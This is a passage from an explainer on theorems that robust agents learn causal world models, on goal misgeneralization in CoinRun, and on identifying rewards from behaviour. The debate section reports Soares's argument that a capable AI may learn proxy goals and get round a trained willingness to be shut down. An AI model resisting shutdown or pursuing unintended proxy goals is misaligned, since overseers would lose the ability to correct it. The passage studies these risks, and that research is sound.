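In the example, suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. Under do(X = 0), it can then switch at any q where the two actions differ by no more than 0.1 in expected utility, a range from 0.643 to 0.786. An observer who treated the switching point as exact would estimate p as between 0.64 and 0.78, when the true value is 0.7. If the regret could be as high as 0.4, the agent would never have to switch.

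The recovered graph also becomes less complete. The observer includes an arrow only if the change in probability is larger than the agent's mistakes could produce, so the procedure never adds a false arrow but can miss weak influences. At a regret of 0.1, an influence that moves a probability from 0.7 to 0.1 would still be visible, while one that moves it from 0.7 to 0.65 could go unnoticed.

A step-by-step reconstruction on the forum LessWrong, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the proof of Theorem 2 relies on three unstated assumptions. The assumptions are that the near-optimal agent does not choose at random, that its regret is small for each possible observation and not only on average, and that its switching points are slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones. The third may not hold, because an agent could instead switch back and forth several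 times.

These gaps matter little in the two-action example. The agent observes nothing, so average regret and regret for each observation are the same. It can switch back and forth only between 0.643 and 0.786, because outside that range the wrong action would exceed the allowed regret. If it chooses at random, the observer can record whichever action it takes more often. That will be the wrong action only where the two actions differ in expected utility by at most 0.2, so the error at most roughly doubles. A proof for environments in general would have to include such fixes explicitly.

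### Theorem 3: from the model back to the policies

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can find the best policy for any soft intervention by computing each action's expected utility in the changed environment and choosing the action with the highest. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε. The theorem holds for any utility defined on the model's variables.

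The theorems give a stronger result together than separately. Theorems 1 and 2 require robustness only to mixtures of local interventions, but the resulting model is enough to handle every soft intervention, including those that give a variable new causes. This result shows only that the model contains the necessary information, and computing the best action from it could take far too long in a large environment.

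### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with two hidden variables, X and Y, and one decision between two actions. They randomly chose the probabilities, the utilities, and whether X caused Y or Y caused X. Their simulated agent computed the expected utility of both actions and picked one at random whenever both were within the allowed regret.

When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the procedure identified the causal direction correctly in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This difference is measured before any shift, so after a shift that brought the two expected utilities close together, the agent could choose either action. The error in the estimated probabilities seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

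This shows that the procedure tolerates a good deal of random error, at least in the smallest setting that contains a causal question. The experimenters knew the utility, could set the hidden variables at will, and had to determine the direction of only one arrow. They also did not train an agent. A trained agent might make systematic mistakes, which would bias the estimates, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

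The simulation also does not show that the procedure would be practical in larger environments. Ceriscioli and Mohan calculate that the running time of their version grows exponentially with the number of variables, because it tries every combination of values. Thirty variables with two values each have over a billion combinations.

### In what sense the agent has learned a model

The claim that a robust agent must have learned a causal model is true under several conditions and in a particular sense of "learned".

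The observer has to know the utility. In the example, a switching point of 0.714 implies p = 0.7 only because the observer knows that action 0 wins or loses by 1. If action 0 won by 3 when Y = 0 and still lost by 1 when Y = 1, the same switching point would imply p = 0.35. An observer who assumed the wrong utility would therefore extract the wrong causal model from the same behaviour. The observer also needs a list of the environment's variables.

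The agent has to be robust to a very large number of shifts. There are four local interventions on a variable with two values: leave it alone, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Ten such variables allow over a million combinations, even without counting mixtures of them. The combinations must cover every variable that affects the utility, including latent variables, which the agent does not observe. The proof also relies on some of the least natural shifts, in which nearly every variable is fixed and the agent observes nothing. An agent could handle every change it is likely to meet and still respond badly to these. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that the requirement is strong. They expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

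The theorems concern the information in a policy, not how the agent represents that information. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can use it to answer every question they could answer with the model. In the example, an agent could store just the rule "take action 0 if q is above 0.714". The rule implies that p = 0.7, but nothing inside the agent has to correspond to Y. Similarly, an economist can construct a utility function from a person's consistent choices without showing that the person calculates utilities.

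This is still more than earlier work had established. Richens and Everitt point out that the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial. The theorem is often cited as proof that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls. Richens and Everitt's own theorems specify what an observer can recover from the controller and how accurately.

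Finally, the agent may not have had a causal model before the shift. For example, an agent could respond to every new environment by trying both actions a thousand times and keeping the better one. It has low regret after this trial period, so its final policies satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2, and an observer could extract the causal model from them. But the agent started with no model, and the information came from the environments it visited. Richens and Everitt say that a policy oracle specifies only the agent's policies, not the data behind them. To conclude that an agent already had a causal model when training ended, we have to assume that it adapts without any new data. Richens and Everitt focus on this case in their main discussion.

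### Agents that have to work out what changed

A policy oracle takes the shift as an input, whereas a real agent usually has to infer from its observations that something has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that knowing the shift can only make the task easier. An agent that has low regret without this information could ignore it and still have low regret, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

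The reply is valid, but it doesn't explain how such an agent could exist. In the example with X and Y, an agent that observes nothing and doesn't know the shift has to behave the same way under every shift, so it cannot have low regret under all of them. An agent that doesn't know the shift needs observations from which it can infer the shift.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to do this from their own experience. Imagine a robot that works in two buildings and always reaches the same junction. The left-hand door is locked in one building and the right-hand door in the other, but the junction looks the same in both. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must arrive at the junction with different memories. Yamin and colleagues prove this for any pair of environments that require incompatible actions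 in the same state, and they calculate how different the memories must be:

distance between memory distributions ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For each building, η is the robot's overall shortfall from the best possible performance, divided by the reward lost by a wrong turn and by the probability of reaching the junction. (The full formula also discounts later rewards.) If the robot always reaches the junction, a wrong turn loses 10 units of reward, and the shortfall in each building is at most 1, then each η is at most 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

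But the robot could meet this requirement by remembering only which building it is in, without knowing how either building works. Yamin and colleagues show that one can recover the environment's dynamics from the agent's memory if that memory is also enough to estimate the value of every action for a range of additional goals. The result depends heavily on this condition, because they choose goals for which the value of an action is an average over the states that might come next. An agent that can estimate enough of these values already has most of the information about the dynamics.

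Another approach is to give the agent a causal model from the start. In *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a planner that does not know which shift has occurred, so it tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequence of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the current state.) They prove that, even with this extra uncertainty, the problem keeps the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on.

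### Actions that affect the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, because it mainly simplifies their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that an optimal policy oracle also determines the causal model when actions affect the environment. The paper identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

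The method in the earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan requires the observer to know in advance the agent's utility, which variables its decision directly affects, and the probabilities that govern those variables. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler and knows the month but not whether it will rain. Its utility rewards wet grass and penalizes use of the sprinkler. The observer must already know how rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The procedure then recovers the rest of the model, such as how likely rain is in each month.

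The requirement is weaker when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. The observer needs to know only an action's effects within the same time step, and can recover its effects on the next step. This works if the rules of the environment stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an irrigation system that raises soil moisture in the dry season but makes almost no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who looked at only two consecutive rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect moisture. The workshop paper also requires an optimal agent and leaves agents with some regret to future work.

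### The causal discovery problem inside transfer learning

In *transfer learning*, a system trains on data from one or more source environments and must then perform well in a target environment for which it has less data, or none. Richens and Everitt show that if any transfer learning algorithm produces low-regret policies for all the shifts their theorems cover, its training data must be enough to identify the causal model, because an observer could recover that model from the policies. The algorithm has therefore solved a causal discovery problem, even if it wasn't designed to.

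The earlier puzzle, in which X and Y agree 90% of the time, shows why this is a real restriction. Suppose the system sees X, must guess the label Y, and has data only from the source. The algorithm then produces the same policy whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If the target environment flips X, guessing that Y matches X has a regret of 0.8 if Y causes X, and guessing the opposite has the same regret if X causes Y. The best compromise is to choose between the two guesses by tossing a coin, which has a regret of 0.4 in either case. More source data or a larger network would not reduce this regret.

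Data from the target can help even without labels. Suppose the target environment fixes Y at 1. X will then be 1 in 90% of the new cases if Y causes X, but still in only half of them if X causes Y. The system can therefore infer the causal direction from the new values of X alone, provided the shift is known to have acted on Y. Otherwise, a direct change to the mechanism of X could explain the same data.

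Richens and Everitt suggest using this connection to turn impossibility results about causal discovery into ones about transfer learning. Such results would apply to algorithms that have to succeed in every environment consistent with their data. An algorithm with a built-in preference for "Y causes X" would have zero regret wherever that was true. If the target environments never flipped X or changed it in any other way that mattered, the original policy would work for either causal direction, so the algorithm would not need to discover which was true.

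## Whether robustness also fixes the goal

These theorems do not guarantee that a robust agent has the intended goal, because whether an agent counts as robust depends on the utility someone uses to score it. An accurate causal model of CoinRun distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, but this does not imply that a robust agent will go for the coin.

### The argument step by step

The full argument mixes definitions, theorems and an inference:

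1. Regret is relative to a stated utility. This is a definition. Richens and Everitt take the utility as known, and their shifts change the environment but never the utility.
2. An agent with low regret on the intended utility under every shift in a set does not misgeneralize within that set. This follows from the definitions, since goal misgeneralization requires a bad score on the intended goal.
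3. An agent with low regret on a proxy utility, under all the shifts that Theorem 2 covers, has also learned an approximate causal model. This is Theorem 2 with the proxy as the utility.
4. A causal model contains enough information to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables. This is Theorem 3.
5. An accurate causal model is compatible with either goal, so finding one in an agent does not show which goal the agent pursues. This is an inference from steps 3 and 4.

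Step 2 is little help in predicting behaviour because it takes as given how the agent scores outside training. A developer usually knows only the training score and has to guess the rest. The step also covers only behaviour within the set. If every coin in the set is yellow and nothing else is, an agent that seeks yellow objects has zero regret on the intended utility wherever the coin lies, but it would still go wrong in a level that contained a yellow key.

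Step 3 holds only if the proxy meets the theorem's assumptions, including the one that its best policy depends on the environment.

Step 5 also needs qualifying, because Theorem 1 recovers only the ancestors of the utility in question. In an example with six environment variables, Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers five and leaves out the sixth, which doesn't influence the utility, either directly or through what the agent observes. Agents with different goals may therefore have to learn different models. If an agent observes the obstacles and the end of the level but not the coin, a robust coin-seeker must still model where coins lie, but a robust end-seeker need not.

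In the real game the coin appears on the screen, which makes it an ancestor of the proxy utility through the agent's decision. But if the screen always shows clearly where the level ends, the coin never affects the best route for an agent that seeks the end. This environment is then one of the exceptions to "almost all", so the theorem guarantees nothing about the coin here either.

The qualification suggests a test that can rule out robust coin-seeking but not confirm it. An agent with no information about what determines the coin's position cannot be a robust coin-seeker, but an agent that has this information may be pursuing either goal.

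### The reward as a mechanism to transport

The training data might fix the goal even if a causal model does not. The reward is a variable with its own mechanism, and in CoinRun this mechanism did not change between training and the new levels. The selection diagram therefore has no S node pointing to the reward, and whatever the training data establish about the reward also holds in the new levels.

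The trouble is that training establishes so little. Here are four rules that could produce the reward, with the reward each one gives to an agent that reaches the coin, the end of the level, both or neither:

| Rule | Both | Neither | Coin only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the end | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach either one | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

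If the coin and the end never separate in training, only the first two columns of rewards occur, and all four rules fit them perfectly. The unchanged mechanism does not help, because nobody has observed the rewards it gives when the coin and the end are apart.

The same gap can occur in a drug trial. Suppose no old people took part in the trial in the source city. Even if recovery worked the same way in both cities, the transport formula would still lack a recovery rate for old people. Statisticians call the condition that fails here positivity, or overlap.

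The corresponding *coverage condition* for goals compares candidate rewards. Training data identify the goal, for the purposes of a new environment, if for any two candidates R₁ and R₂:

R₁ and R₂ agree in every situation that occurs in training implies that R₁ and R₂ have the same best policies in the new environment

This condition has the same form as the definition of identifiability. It can be met by training on more situations or by starting with fewer candidate goals. An inductive bias towards some goals reduces the number of candidates, but it helps only if the intended goal is among those it favours.

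Transportability theory avoids the problem by assuming that the analyst has the results of every possible experiment in the source environment. An experimenter who could move the coin during training would get the missing data, but an agent that trains on a fixed collection of levels never sees it.

More data of the same kind would not close the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a learner could see every possible course of events from the starting states, each with its exact total reward, and still have no information about the reward for steps that are unreachable from those states. The same is true of a learner that sees unlimited human judgments about which of two courses of events is better.

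### Levels that separate the candidates

Levels with the coin somewhere other than the end would settle the matter. If an agent runs to the end of such a level without touching the coin and earns 0, this rules out "reach the end" and "reach either one". If it touches the coin without going to the end and earns 10, this rules out "reach the end" and "reach both". Together the two observations leave only the intended rule. A single level can supply both if the agent tries both routes, but an agent that runs to the end every time would make only the first observation.

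Even when training separates the coin from the end of the level, the coin's colour and shape still occur with it. If eight features always occurred together in training and the goal was exactly one of them, three well-chosen levels would be enough to identify it. Each level would split the remaining features between two objects, and rewarding only one object would eliminate half of them. But this requires a complete list of the features, which nobody has for a realistic environment. The agent may also fail to learn the right goal from informative levels, since training may give a handful of levels too little weight.

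A worse problem arises if the reward is wrong in exactly the levels that distinguish the candidate goals. Suppose that the coin is at the end in 990 of 1,000 levels and elsewhere in the other ten, where a programming error rewards the agent for reaching the end. The reward is then correct in 99% of levels. But the 990 levels fit both goals equally well, and the other ten fit only the goal of reaching the end, so a learner that fits the data perfectly will run to the end.

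If the error affected only three of the ten levels, seeking the coin would conflict with the reward on three levels and seeking the end would conflict with it on seven, so a learner that minimized mistakes would still choose the coin. With two candidate goals, the reward has to be correct in more than half of the situations that distinguish them, and its overall accuracy is almost irrelevant.

A failure of this kind is not goal misgeneralization, because the reward was incorrect, but the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. Human evaluators are most likely to make mistakes when an answer is convincing but false, and those are the same situations that distinguish a system that learned to give correct answers from one that learned to give convincing ones.

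### What behaviour reveals about a goal

An observer may have to infer an agent's learned goal from its behaviour alone. Recovering a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, motivate it with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. A model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when the government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. Predicting their new decisions requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

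Some of the ambiguity in this problem is harmless. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes an agent's choices. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Other ambiguities matter as soon as the environment changes. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, but less than x, and pass through y only when this does not lengthen the path. In this grid, the agent would behave the same way under either explanation. When the walls are rearranged so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y, which rules out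 the first explanation.

Cao and colleagues calculate how much ambiguity about the reward a single environment leaves. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The agent's choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so its policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 unknowns and 400 facts.

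The calculation assumes that the agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, so that the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less.

The ambiguity arises because behaviour reflects the sum of an action's immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible. An agent that keeps pressing a lever to release food may value the food or the pressing itself. Both explanations fit while the lever works, but they predict different behaviour once someone disconnects it.

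Whether such ambiguity matters depends on the use that someone makes of the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this with two functions of the true reward: f gives the data that the reward generates, and g gives whatever the user wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if, for any two rewards:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

When g is the best policy in the same environment, nearly every kind of data studied is sufficient. One exception is error-free comparisons, which show that one outcome is better than another but not by how much.

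When g is the best policy in a different environment, the guarantee usually fails. Suppose that pressing a button opens door A half the time and door B half the time. The true reward is 10 for A and 0 for B, so pressing the button earns 5 on average. A learned reward of 0 for A and 10 for B gives the same average and leads to the same behaviour. If someone then rewires the button to always open A, pressing it earns 10 under the true reward and 0 under the learned one.

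Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's consequences differ between the two environments, the learned reward can assign that action any average reward in the new one. This applies to any data that can be computed from the expected long-run value of each action, including the agent's policy. It also affects agents that learn only these values, as many reinforcement learning systems do. For example, the value of pressing the button contains no information about which door was worth opening. However, this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, and not on the action's outcome.

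A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that for methods with this ambiguity, any difference in the consequences of actions removes the guarantee of transfer. It proves a similar result for transfer between agents that discount future rewards at different rates.

Observers who infer an agent's reward from its behaviour are also limited by which states the agent visits. Skalse and colleagues explain that if an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour constrains the reward in unvisited states only by showing that they are not rewarding enough for the agent to have gone there. When the states an agent can reach in the new environment are very different from those in the old one, the learned reward depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning method.

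### How many environments are enough

An observer who can design environments freely needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay or move to the other state. One environment can test every pair at once, which halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. The observer repeats this until one candidate remains, and finds the least rewarding state in the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

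With 1,024 states, this takes ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven more to measure every reward to within 1% of the full range.

Richens and Everitt use the same kind of gamble in their proof, where the observer knows the utility and measures the probabilities. An observer could also use the shifts in their theorems to measure the utility. In the earlier example with the hidden variable Y, suppose the observer sets Y to 0 with probability q and to 1 otherwise, so that the agent has nothing to estimate. If action 0 is better by 1 when Y = 0 and worse by 1 when Y = 1, an optimal agent switches actions at q = 0.5. If action 0 is better by 3 when Y = 0 and worse by 1 when Y = 1, the agent switches at q = 0.25.

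An observer who could apply every shift would therefore not need to know the utility in advance, apart from its units and any amounts that are the same for every action. This is consistent with step 5 of the argument, because the agent's choices under the full range of shifts determine the goal even though the causal model does not.

Real observers have fewer environments to choose from. Amin and Singh suggest choosing, at each stage, the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They tested this on mazes with 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best of over a thousand combinations of maze and settings gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

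Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to identify its reward up to a constant, if the consequences of its actions differ enough between them. Observing the same agent with two different discount rates can also be enough. But they assume that the observer knows the agent's policies exactly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that small errors can undo this result. Their example has two states, and the agent earns a reward for being in state 1. In one environment its actions don't affect the next state, and in the other they have almost no effect. These environments satisfy the condition for identifying the reward, but the opposite reward, which penalizes state 1, explains the agent's behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, where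 actions control the next state, a system that uses the opposite reward performs very badly on the true one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They prove that accurate enough data from two sufficiently different environments support approximate transfer to any other environment with the same states and actions, while data from one environment support transfer only to slightly different ones. Transfer is approximate if the best policy for the learned reward has low regret on the true reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is stricter and requires the two rewards to have identical best policies in every environment in the set.

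The latest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), addresses which environments to observe when demonstrations are expensive. The observer goes through a fixed list of environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one from which it can still learn the most. After n rounds, the worst regret across the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, however long the list is. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed.

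The method's guarantee is weaker for environments outside the list, where some error can remain no matter how much data is available. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the features for CoinRun included the end of the level but nothing about the coin, the method could not recover the intended goal from any number of levels.

All these results concern an agent that pursues one fixed reward, either nearly optimally or with a known pattern of mistakes. A trained network may not fit that description. If it doesn't, the reward that best explains its behaviour in a few environments may not predict its behaviour in a new one.

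### The debate over capabilities and goals

Some researchers expect competence to survive a change of environment more reliably than goals do. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues influentially for this view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that an AI system will at some point become highly capable in areas far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment (its pursuit of the goals its designers intended) will not carry over. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

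Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares good capabilities to a well that systems tend to fall into. In his view, a system's objective is a "free parameter" of this well, and nothing comparable draws the system towards the intended objective. He adds that a capable system has reasons to get round constraints such as a trained willingness to be shut down, because being shut down would interfere with almost any objective.

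Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people came to want food and sex for their own sake, and when they became capable enough they invented condoms. One commenter on the essay replied that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas an AI system could learn a model of the world and a reward function separately and then plan with both. The commenter thought this would make alignment generalize better, though not nearly well enough to solve the problem.

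Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. The reward models that developers use to score an AI system's outputs work even though they are often small additions to a much larger network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. A system that is uncertain about an outcome can assume it is bad, whereas acting well under uncertainty requires careful exploration. Millidge also argues that language models learn human values with almost no extra training, because people write about them so much.

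Another of Millidge's reasons was that AI agents struggled to carry out long tasks in complex environments. That evidence is now weaker, since agents complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Millidge argues mainly that AI systems will *understand* human values, and Soares's argument can hold even if they do. Soares says in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions is weak evidence about what a more capable system would pursue. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise argues that the main obstacle is not that systems will be confused about what their supervisors want. Millidge admits they don't fully understand how to instil values in a system, and warns that a system which optimizes hard against a reward model may find that model's flaws.

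Theorem 3 supports Soares's premise about the free parameter, since the same causal model can be used with any utility over its variables. Theorems 1 and 2 give some support to his premise about convergence. Agents that are robust in the same environment, and whose utilities have the same causes, must have approximately the same causal model however they were trained. But this result applies to one environment with a fixed set of variables. It does not show that a system will acquire general skills that carry over to physics or bioengineering, or that it will do so suddenly. The theorems also do not cover whether a capable system would resist shutdown.

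The premise that nothing draws a system towards the intended objective is also unsettled. Training with a correct reward does draw it that way in situations where the intended goal and a proxy favour different behaviour, because an agent with the wrong goal earns less there. Outside training, a system that continues to learn can correct a mistaken causal model, because the mistake lowers its utility by its own standard. But having a proxy goal doesn't lower its utility by that standard, so nothing prompts a correction unless somebody else intervenes.

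*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both sides and partly reconciles them. It traces some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous an AI system will be and how closely people will supervise it, though its author remains mostly pessimistic.

The theorems also partly support Millidge's claim that values come as part of a general model of the world. If people's approval is among the causes of a system's utility, a system that is robust in the theorems' sense must model what people approve of. This holds whether the system wants to help people or only needs their cooperation, so robustness does not favour either goal. Once the causal model exists, an unintended goal can be as simple to specify as the intended one. In CoinRun, it takes one variable to pick out either the coin or the end of the level. The theorems ignore how much computation a task takes, so they cannot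 confirm or refute the claim that judging is easier than acting.

Some direct evidence suggests that the effects of alignment training can fade as tests become less like the training material. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents intended to make it either more or less aligned. The two versions behaved differently in tests close to the training material, but their alignment scores were not substantially different in more realistic tests of chat and of work as an agent. This is evidence against alignment generalizing by default, but it concerns one model and one training method. Showing that capabilities generalize further than alignment would require measuring how far a skill learned in the same way carries over to the same tests.

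## How far past behaviour predicts behaviour in a new environment

An observer who cannot design environments may have only the data from an agent's training. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which actions such an observer can rule out in a new environment. Their observer knows the utility, the situations the agent faced and the results of its decisions, but not the causal model that guides its choices.

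### Grounding and the preference gap

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model and picks the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. As in Richens and Everitt's theorems, the model need not match anything stored inside the agent.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts the results of every decision there. Write P_d for the true distribution of all the variables V when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for the distribution in the agent's model. Grounding means:

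P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

It is reasonable to assume that an agent is grounded after long reinforcement learning in the environment. This assumption is much weaker than the robustness in Richens and Everitt's theorems, because it covers only changes to the agent's own decision. A grounded agent can still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed another variable.

The *preference gap* between decisions d and d∗ is the difference in their expected utility after a shift σ, in situation c, according to the agent's model:

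Δ(d over d∗) = Ê[Y | do(σ), do(d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ), do(d∗), c]

Utility Y runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer cannot compute the gap but can find its lowest value across all models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, d is better than d∗ in every such model, so the agent will not choose d∗.

An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

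### Two models that fit the same patients

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, has two possible values and also affects recovery. The patients are of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see:

| Patient type | Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
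| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 0 works for 40% of these patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so a grounded AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose the AI then treats patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at Z = 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the other three types always had Z = 0 in training, so the training data contain no information about how they respond to treatment when Z = 1.

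Bellot and colleagues give two models that both reproduce the table exactly but fill this gap differently:

| Success rate when Z is fixed at 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would keep using treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. In the example the first model is the true one, so the second AI would cure 20% of patients instead of 80%. It would still have the intended goal, although an observer might conclude otherwise from its behaviour.

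The limits on the preference gap follow from the 40% of patients who had Z = 1 anyway. Treatment 1 cures all of them. It might cure all or none of the remaining 60% once their blood pressure changes, so its success rate is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 cures half of the 40%, so its success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are therefore:

Δ(1 over 0) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

Δ(0 over 1) = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

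Both are negative, so each treatment is worse than the other in some model that fits the data, and the observer can rule out neither treatment. The data narrow the range somewhat, since treatment 1 can be at most 0.4 worse and at most 0.8 better. But these limits don't measure how likely each model is, so they don't show that the AI will probably choose treatment 1.

### When the observer can rule out a decision

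Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for a known intervention do(Z = z). Let s_d be the average utility of decision d among training cases with situation c and Z = z, and let r_d = 1 − P_d(z) be the share of cases that the intervention would alter. The observer can rule out d∗ if and only if, for some other decision d:

s_d P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + r_d) > (s_d∗ P_d∗(c, z) + r_d∗) / (P_d∗(c, z) + r_d∗)

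The left side is the worst case for d, in which every altered case ends up in situation c and scores 0. The right side is the best case for d∗, in which every altered case ends up in c and scores 1. The medical AI observes nothing before it decides, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the calculation above.

If the decision does not affect Z, the condition can hold only when the training cases with both c and z outnumber the cases that the intervention alters. For the medical AI, this means that more than half the patients must already have Z = 1. Only 40% did, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment, whatever the recovery rates. Suppose instead that 90% had Z = 1, and that treatment 1 cured all of these patients and treatment 0 cured half. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could rule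 out treatment 0. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the end of the level alters every training case, so the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

The formula depends on the results of each decision, not on how often the agent chose it. The data are evidence about the environment, and become evidence about the agent's beliefs only under the assumption of grounding. The observer also needs results for every decision, but an agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation produces no data on the alternatives.

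Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments, in each of which experimenters have fixed some of the variables that the shift will fix. The observer calculates the worst case for d and the best case for d∗ from each environment's data, then uses the highest worst case and the lowest best case. Suppose the new patients will all have Z = 1 and follow a strict diet, but only 32% of the original patients did both. From those patients alone, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Now suppose the AI also trained in a trial that fixed Z at 1, and 80% of the patients there kept to the diet. If treatment 1 cured all of those dieters and treatment 0 cured a quarter of them, treatment 1 would succeed at least 80% of the time in the new environment and treatment 0 at most 40%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

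Bellot and colleagues say this condition is exact too, but their proof covers only two environments. With three, the condition can miss a decision that the data rule out. Suppose half the patients diet, the other half exercise, and nobody does both. One trial makes everyone diet, so the patients who would otherwise only exercise do both. Another makes everyone exercise, so the patients who would otherwise only diet do both. Treatment 1 cures everybody in all three environments and treatment 0 cures nobody. Together, the trials show what happens when each kind of patient does both, so treatment 0 is worse under a shift that makes everyone do both. But the formula takes each limit from a single environment, so it shows only that treatment 1 cures at least half the patients and treatment 0 at most half, which is not enough to rule out treatment 0.

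### Shifts that nobody has specified

An agent often learns that something will be different without learning how. For example, a hospital may tell the medical AI that blood pressure works differently in its patients. By Theorem 3, the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data, so the observer can rule out nothing. The data include each patient's outcome only at the blood pressure that patient had. An unspecified shift could give every patient the other blood pressure value, and a model that fits the data can predict any outcome at that value.

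Unlabelled data from the new environment can help. Theorem 4 assumes that the agent and the observer both know how common each situation is after the shift, but not how well each decision works. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training, and that it can see each patient's blood pressure. Consider the patients with Z = 1:

- **Treatment 1:** It cures the 40% of people who would have had Z = 1 under the old mechanism. Up to 10 percentage points of these may now have Z = 0, which leaves at least 30 out of 90, or a third.
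- **Treatment 0:** It cures at most 80% of people when Z = 1, which is at most 80 out of 90, or 89%.
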